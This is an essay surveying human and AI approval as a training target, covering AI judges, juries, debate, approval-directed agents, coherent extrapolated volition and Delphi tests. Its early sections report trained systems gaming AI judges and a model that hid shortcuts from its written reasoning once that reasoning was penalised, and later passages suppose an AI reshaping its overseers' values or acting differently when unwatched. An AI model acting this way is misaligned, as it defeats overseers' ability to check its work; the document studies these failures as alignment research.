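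For AI judges, more time means more reasoning before the verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that systems trained with judges that reasoned scored much higher with a stronger "gold-standard" judge than systems trained with judges that didn't. But they earned their high scores partly by giving answers that misled AI judges, including on a widely used benchmark. Since the gold standard was itself an AI model, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was real.

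Averaging the verdicts of eleven judges with independent errors raises the quality of the most approved of 100 answers from 1.8 to 2.4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, close to what Yang and colleagues found for repeated verdicts from some models, the quality rises only to 1.9. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, every reward was the average of eight verdicts from one judge, but the solver without a critic still exploited it.

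Using different models may not help much if they make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly change accuracy under any voting or discussion rule.

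The same paper describes theoretical work from 2026 by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. They show that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The arithmetic supports this if the jurors really differ. If three jurors have unrelated blind spots, each covering one answer in 1,000, only about three answers in a million fall into two or more of them. Persuading the jury then takes several hundred times as much effort, which may be enough in practice. But a blind spot that all three share still covers one answer in 1,000. Voudouris and colleagues also think juries must withstand the worst claims a debater could choose.

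**Opposing advocates.** A critic can respond to the specific answer the judge is evaluating, so it may reduce the judge's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues' results support this, at least for mathematics. The solver exploited a weaker judge sooner, but when the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when the judge saw only one. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, also did worse than the plain version. In early trials, a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver did worse too, or at best made no difference. The benefit seems to require an opponent that keeps improving. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a general reason: strong enough training against any fixed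 judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

Judges could also ask to see how a system reached its answer, but the system supplies that information itself, and training can change it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cites this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

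## Idealized approval as a standard for AI

Training on ordinary approval also rewards the mistakes that judges miss. Some proposals therefore aim for the verdict people would give if they knew more, thought for longer or heard stronger arguments. The proposals differ in which of these conditions they change and in who works out the verdict.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks what people should want a superintelligent AI to do. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred says but doesn't help him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

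Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity. He says the AI should act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". These changes would improve people's characters as well as their knowledge. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

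The AI works this out from a model of people's minds. Yudkowsky names three things that make the result less trustworthy. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard that volition would be to explain to the person as she is now.

Different people's volitions also have to agree, but the AI doesn't settle this by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

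### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more modest target. For each action available to it, an AI estimates the rating its human overseer would give after considering the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* describes a version in which the AI picks the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection", and adds that a formal version needs formal definitions of both the operator and reflection.

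Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two can recognise. If he plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best moves.

How Hugh uses the scale also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh would know for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. An AI can therefore predict approval perfectly and still act badly if the ratings don't reflect the stakes.

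In 2016, Christiano described one way to make "at length" precise. Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. If Hugh and his copies each split their question into three, and this continues for ten levels, the process uses more than 88,000 copies. The copies are no wiser or kinder than Hugh, but together they can give a question far more attention than he could alone. They share his blind spots, so asking more copies the same question won't correct a mistake, though one of them might uncover it by asking a different question.

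This approach is attractive because it might discourage manipulation. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains why, following the researcher Abram Demski. (IDA is Christiano's method for building such agents.) An AI that seeks a high future rating from a person has a reason to deceive or brainwash her. If it instead judges each plan by what she would think of it now, it has no such reason, because she would disapprove of a plan to brainwash her.

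But no person can rate billions of plans, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the human rater, and the substitute's ratings may differ from the human's. A commenter on the post also argued that if imagined approval diverges from what is good, no feedback corrects it.

### Debate

In a debate, the judge is an ordinary person, and the debaters improve the arguments she hears. In Irving and colleagues' example about choosing a holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's own confidence is not enough to end the debate, because she might have felt sure about Bali before she heard about the passport. The target is therefore a verdict that survives every objection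 the debaters can find.

Human judges are expensive, so a model trained to predict their verdicts could judge most of the debates. After training, the AI can answer without a debate.

| Proposal | What improves | What stays as it is | Who works out the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowledge, thinking, character and shared experience | The people it starts from | The AI, from a model of everyone's mind |
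| Approval-directed agent | Time to consider each action | The overseer's basic abilities and values | The AI, by predicting the overseer |
| Hugh consulting copies | The amount of attention | Hugh's abilities and character | In practice, a model trained to imitate him |
| Debate | The arguments | The judge | The judge, or a model that predicts her |

### How far to idealize

A more idealized verdict may be better, but it is also harder to predict. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions after an hour's thought, and an AI predicts her answer correctly 98% of the time. Suppose also that she would be right 99% of the time after a thousand years of thought, but the AI can predict that answer only 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the AI is right 74% of the time when it predicts her one-hour answer and just under 70% when it predicts her thousand-year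 answer. Nobody could measure the 99% and 70% figures, because nobody has seen what a person concludes after a thousand years.

Christiano also worried that thinking for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities, for instance by convincing him that he lives in a simulation. Christiano suggested using what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk, a situation close enough to real life to make his answer predictable.

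Yudkowsky still counts the judgments of our far-future selves, but he limits what the AI may do because of them. If those selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have, but it should not fill our lives with cheesecake.

### Evidence of the right answer, or what makes it right

If people could still be wrong after all these improvements, their approval is evidence of a right answer that exists independently of it. We call this the evidence reading. On the defining reading, they could not be wrong, because their approval makes an answer right.

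*Justice After Identity* (2026) takes the evidence reading and holds that human preferences bear on alignment but "are not its final standard". It points out that a model that resists a common prejudice might be accused of failing to represent human values, because many people hold that prejudice.

Several philosophers have defended the defining reading. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and vividly imagines every non-moral fact, has no personal interests or attachments at stake, and is consistent but otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral facts because an observer who already knew what was right would make the definition circular. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Charles Sanders Peirce had similarly said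 in 1878 that the true opinion on any question is the one that everybody who investigates it is fated to accept in the end.

On Peirce's view, a consensus can be false. Physicists in 1942 agreed on a value for the speed of light that later inquiry corrected, so by his standard they were wrong.

Experiments on questions with known answers bear directly on the evidence reading. If people get closer to the truth as their conditions improve, their verdicts in better conditions deserve more trust. The experiments can't refute the defining reading, because it makes an ideal verdict on a question of value correct by definition. But they still matter to it for two reasons.

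One difficulty is that somebody has to find out what the ideal verdict would be, which is a factual question. A week-long panel can get it wrong, and so can an AI that predicts such a panel. Researchers could test small steps towards the ideal, such as whether a panel's verdict after an hour predicts its verdict after a month. Such a test wouldn't show how well the verdict after a month predicts the ideal one.

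The other is that value judgments contain factual beliefs. The cardiologists who approved of drugs to suppress extra heartbeats wanted their patients to live. An ideal observer would have known that the drugs killed people, so the cardiologists' approval was a mistake on both readings.

Correcting the facts doesn't always settle a disagreement, however. The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s and found that they tolerated children's rough treatment of captured birds. He could not trace their disagreement with him to any belief about whether birds feel pain, and he later objected to Firth that two ideal observers might disagree. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports similar evidence from a survey of about 1,000 workers in the United States. A substantial share said that their views on questions such as abortion would stay the same even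 if they changed their minds about relevant facts, such as whether the fetus was conscious. But they were predicting their own reactions, and they may have underestimated how much evidence would change their views.

### Are people the source of human values by definition?

Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, who work on combining human and AI judgment, argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, because nothing is a human value unless humans hold it. On their view, an AI's action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even in the best conditions. They accept that people can misjudge their own values, especially under time pressure, so they propose improving the conditions in which people make these judgments. For example, a carefully chosen group could deliberate on a series of questions, and an AI could turn their answers into a draft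 constitution for AI systems. The group could then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradict one another.

A critic in the same exchange agreed about the source but thought making people more accurate was a poor plan. Even in neutral conditions, people's conclusions change with the order in which they read things and the way an argument is framed, so it is unclear what "accurate" would mean. Some people may also regard their snap judgments as part of who they are rather than errors to remove. The critic would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. If an AI could predict a committee's verdict, the committee would not need to meet, and a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

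Bridgers and colleagues asked in reply how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people. Their objection seems right, at least until the AI has a long record of predicting such verdicts. Even then, the record would cover only verdicts from real committees, and an AI might behave differently once nobody was checking.

The argument from definition also proves less than an approval-based scheme needs. It rules out actions that nobody would endorse in the best conditions. It doesn't show that every action people would endorse is right, or whose endorsement counts when they disagree. It also leaves "the best conditions" undefined.

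### Different idealizations may give different verdicts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once took something like the defining reading as his best guess about ethics, but in a 2021 essay he explained why it troubled him. Sometimes a person only needs more information. A man who cares about his puppy's happiness would stop if he learned that the puppy was an unconscious robot. But suppose someone believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and learning more facts may not be enough for him to decide which.

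An idealization therefore needs one of many possible methods for resolving conflicts. For factual questions, we can pick the method that is right most often. But if idealized approval defines the right answers to questions of value, there are no independent answers to test the methods against.

The order in which people learn things may matter too. Suppose a reader starts out neutral and moves one step for each argument she accepts, but dismisses arguments against her view once she is two or more steps from neutral. She reads three arguments for a policy and three against it. If she reads all the arguments for one side first, she ends three steps toward that side. If the arguments alternate, she ends up neutral. She has read the same six arguments in each case, so there is no single view she would hold with full information.

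Carlsmith objects to letting the person herself choose the method, because her present attitudes may conflict or be mistaken. Her idealized attitudes can't choose it either, because a method is needed to idealize them in the first place. Asking them to choose would be like asking a group to vote on how to vote. Her endorsing the method afterwards isn't enough, since successful brainwashing would also pass that test.

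A mind with full information might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why. Carlsmith can't tell whether this idealized self has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Carlsmith allows that different idealizations might converge, or at least overlap. For example, few of his idealized selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks. Idealized approval could then rule out many mistakes even if it couldn't choose among the remaining options. He ends up treating his idealized selves as advisers and leaving the decision to his actual self.

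Researchers could test part of this argument by giving separate panels the same documents in different random orders. If the verdicts depended on the order, an AI told to find the informed verdict would have to choose among several. If the panels agreed, defenders of the defining reading would have some evidence that a single informed verdict exists, but defenders of the evidence reading would still have to ask whether the panels shared an error.

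### Would people accept the result?

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports a survey in which people were generally favourable to letting society settle moral disagreements by democracy, by debate between well-intentioned experts or by thinking for a long time. They stayed favourable even when asked to assume that the procedure reached the opposite of their own view on a polarising topic such as abortion. The paper presents this as evidence that people may support aligning AI to a reflective procedure rather than to individual beliefs.

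Support weakened in a second survey designed to overturn the result, for example by telling respondents that people with opposing moral or political beliefs would make the decisions. Respondents also risked nothing by agreeing to a hypothetical loss. Still, the finding supports using such a procedure for a reason that doesn't depend on the procedure's accuracy. People who disagree about abortion may accept a decision if they think it was reached fairly.

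Even a fair procedure has to work with human judgment as it is. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would happen otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. More time and help should ease the limits on attention and expertise, but may do much less about contested values, since people can understand each other perfectly and still want different things.

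Values can also change while an AI is learning them. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask how talking with AI systems changes what people value. An AI that predicts what a panel would approve of in 2040 could make its prediction come true by changing the panel members' values in conversation before then. A definition of idealized approval would have to specify which influences count as learning and which as interference.

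### Dalkey's tests for value judgments

Dalkey faced a smaller version of this problem in 1969, because organisations were already using Delphi panels to choose objectives. For instance, members might divide 100 points among a company's goals. The prevailing view was that no such judgment could be true or accurate. But Dalkey doubted that executives who had drawn up a list of objectives would accept that any other list was just as good. They seemed to presume their list was in some sense correct.

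If a correct answer exists, he reasoned, people's judgments should behave as they do when people estimate a fact. He proposed three tests.

1. Judgments should be stable. Asking people the same question twice is a poor check because they remember their first answer. Dalkey suggested looking at the spread of a group's answers instead. Answers that are scattered evenly, or that pile up at opposite ends, suggest that the group is not estimating one thing.
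2. Answers should converge when members see the group's answers.
3. Two similar groups should reach similar answers, and feedback should move them in the same direction.

Dalkey and Daniel Rourke later ran such experiments with students, who rated what mattered in education and in the quality of life. They concluded in 1971 that Delphi suited value judgments as well as facts.

A shared bias would pass all three tests. Suppose hospitals ought to give 40 of 100 points to prevention and 60 to treatment. Two panels of 20 doctors, all trained to treat people who are already ill, answer separately. In both panels, the points for prevention cluster around 20, which is about 20 too low, with a standard deviation of 6. The answers still have a single peak and draw closer together after feedback, and the medians of the two panels will probably be within a few points of each other.

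The measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 would have passed similar tests, although they were all too low.

A question can also fail the tests and still have a right answer. Forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 fell into two distant groups and barely moved after weeks of argument, but by 2100 one answer will be correct. Dalkey noted some evidence that personal value judgments converge very little under feedback. This may be because these judgments have no correct answer, or because people feel less need to defer to strangers about their own values than about facts such as the number of telephones in Africa.

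The comparison between groups is the most useful of the three tests. Sherif's groups each settled on a distance for the moving light, but the distances differed between groups, which strongly suggests that nothing outside the groups fixed the answer. The test would be more demanding if the groups came from different professions or countries, because they would share fewer biases. But if they then disagreed, it would be hard to tell whether one group was mistaken or their values differed.

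### From questions with answers to questions without

Some procedures do well on questions with known answers. Their reliability on questions of value depends on whether the conditions that made them work are still present.

One condition is feedback. Forecasters learn from their scores, and traders who are often wrong lose money, but there is no date on which a moral judgment is scored. Regret is a partial substitute, as when Fred opens box A and is disappointed, but it is informative only if the person's values stay fixed. Carlsmith imagines people who try a machine that produces bliss and then come to see time in the machine as the highest good. They would have no regrets, and their satisfaction would not show whether they had discovered something or become addicted.

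Another condition is that someone who is right can show it. Parts of a moral argument meet this condition, since a person can demonstrate that a premise is false or that three beliefs can't all be true. The rest is usually a choice between considerations, such as liberty and safety, and people who share no system for weighing them can't demonstrate an answer. In Laughlin's experiments, the larger faction tended to win on questions like that.

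Averaging also works only if people's errors are at least partly independent, but people who grow up in the same society absorb many of the same moral views. For centuries, large numbers of educated people in many countries accepted slavery, and polling more of them would not have exposed the error. The research agenda in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* lists "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error in human training signals. The phrase makes sense only if people are failing to see something, either an independent moral truth or what they would conclude on better reflection.

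Success on one kind of factual question doesn't always carry over to another, as experts' scores on almanac questions show. It is probably even less likely to carry over to questions about values. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a similar point about alignment research, much of which consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. It says that human approval on those tasks "does not indicate correctness".

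The experiments give better grounds for expecting certain mistakes on questions of value than for expecting right answers. Groups that overlook what only one member knows will probably do so whether they are choosing a student president or discussing justice, because the mistake comes from the way people talk.

### Two replies in defence

A defender of idealized approval can object that students who guess for thirty seconds, or strangers who chat for ten minutes, provide little evidence of what humanity would conclude after centuries of honest discussion. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the experiments as a refutation, but it also removes most of the evidence in favour of the ideal, because the successes of real panels then can't count either. The trend as conditions improve can still count as evidence, and in the experiments that trend owed more to new facts than to extra time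 or further discussion.

The other reply is that every alternative also rests on human judgment. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that today's oversight "bottoms out in human judgement", whether it works by training on people's preferences, writing constitutions for AI or filtering training data. A developer who rejects approval as the standard and writes fixed rules instead still uses her own judgment to choose them.

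This is true, but human judgment can enter in different ways. An AI could try to maximise idealized approval, treat it as one piece of evidence among several, or use it only as a veto. The errors that do the most damage when an AI searches for the most approved action do less damage when people can only reject actions the AI proposes for other reasons. The same paper warns that people are fast becoming the weakest part of oversight as AI outputs grow longer and more complex. The reply therefore shows that people must be involved, but not that their agreement should be final.

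### What designers could do

Designers can score overseers on cases with known answers, whichever reading they accept. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 pieces of an AI's work, and the organisers have planted faults in 50 of them. If the reviewers miss 15, their estimated miss rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Cooke's seed questions use the same idea. The planted faults should include some that a system found by training against reviewers, since these are much harder to notice than ordinary faults.

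*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that training on preferences can be part of oversight only if someone checks approval against independent measures of how good the oversight is. Otherwise, tired or careless raters may reward behaviour that makes them less careful. Useful measures might include how many planted faults people catch and whether they change their verdict when they have more time.

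Panel members should write down their judgments before they talk, so that it is clear whether the discussion changed their minds or only made them surer. Several small panels that have no contact with each other are more informative than one large panel with the same total number of people.

Asking about facts and values separately would help. A panel on a new medical policy could first estimate how many lives it would save and what it would cost, and then say how it would weigh the lives saved against the cost. Organisers could later score the estimates, and if the panel was wrong by a factor of three, they would know which approvals to reopen.

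Where people still disagree, an AI should report the disagreement instead of averaging their answers. *Justice After Identity* notes that a single moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. If half a panel gives a policy 10 out of 100 and the other half gives it 90, the average of 50 matches nobody's view.

Designers could also adopt Yudkowsky's asymmetry and require more agreement for actions that are hard to undo. A panel that wrongly approves a permanent action can't undo it after learning more, whereas it can still approve a reversible policy that it wrongly blocked.
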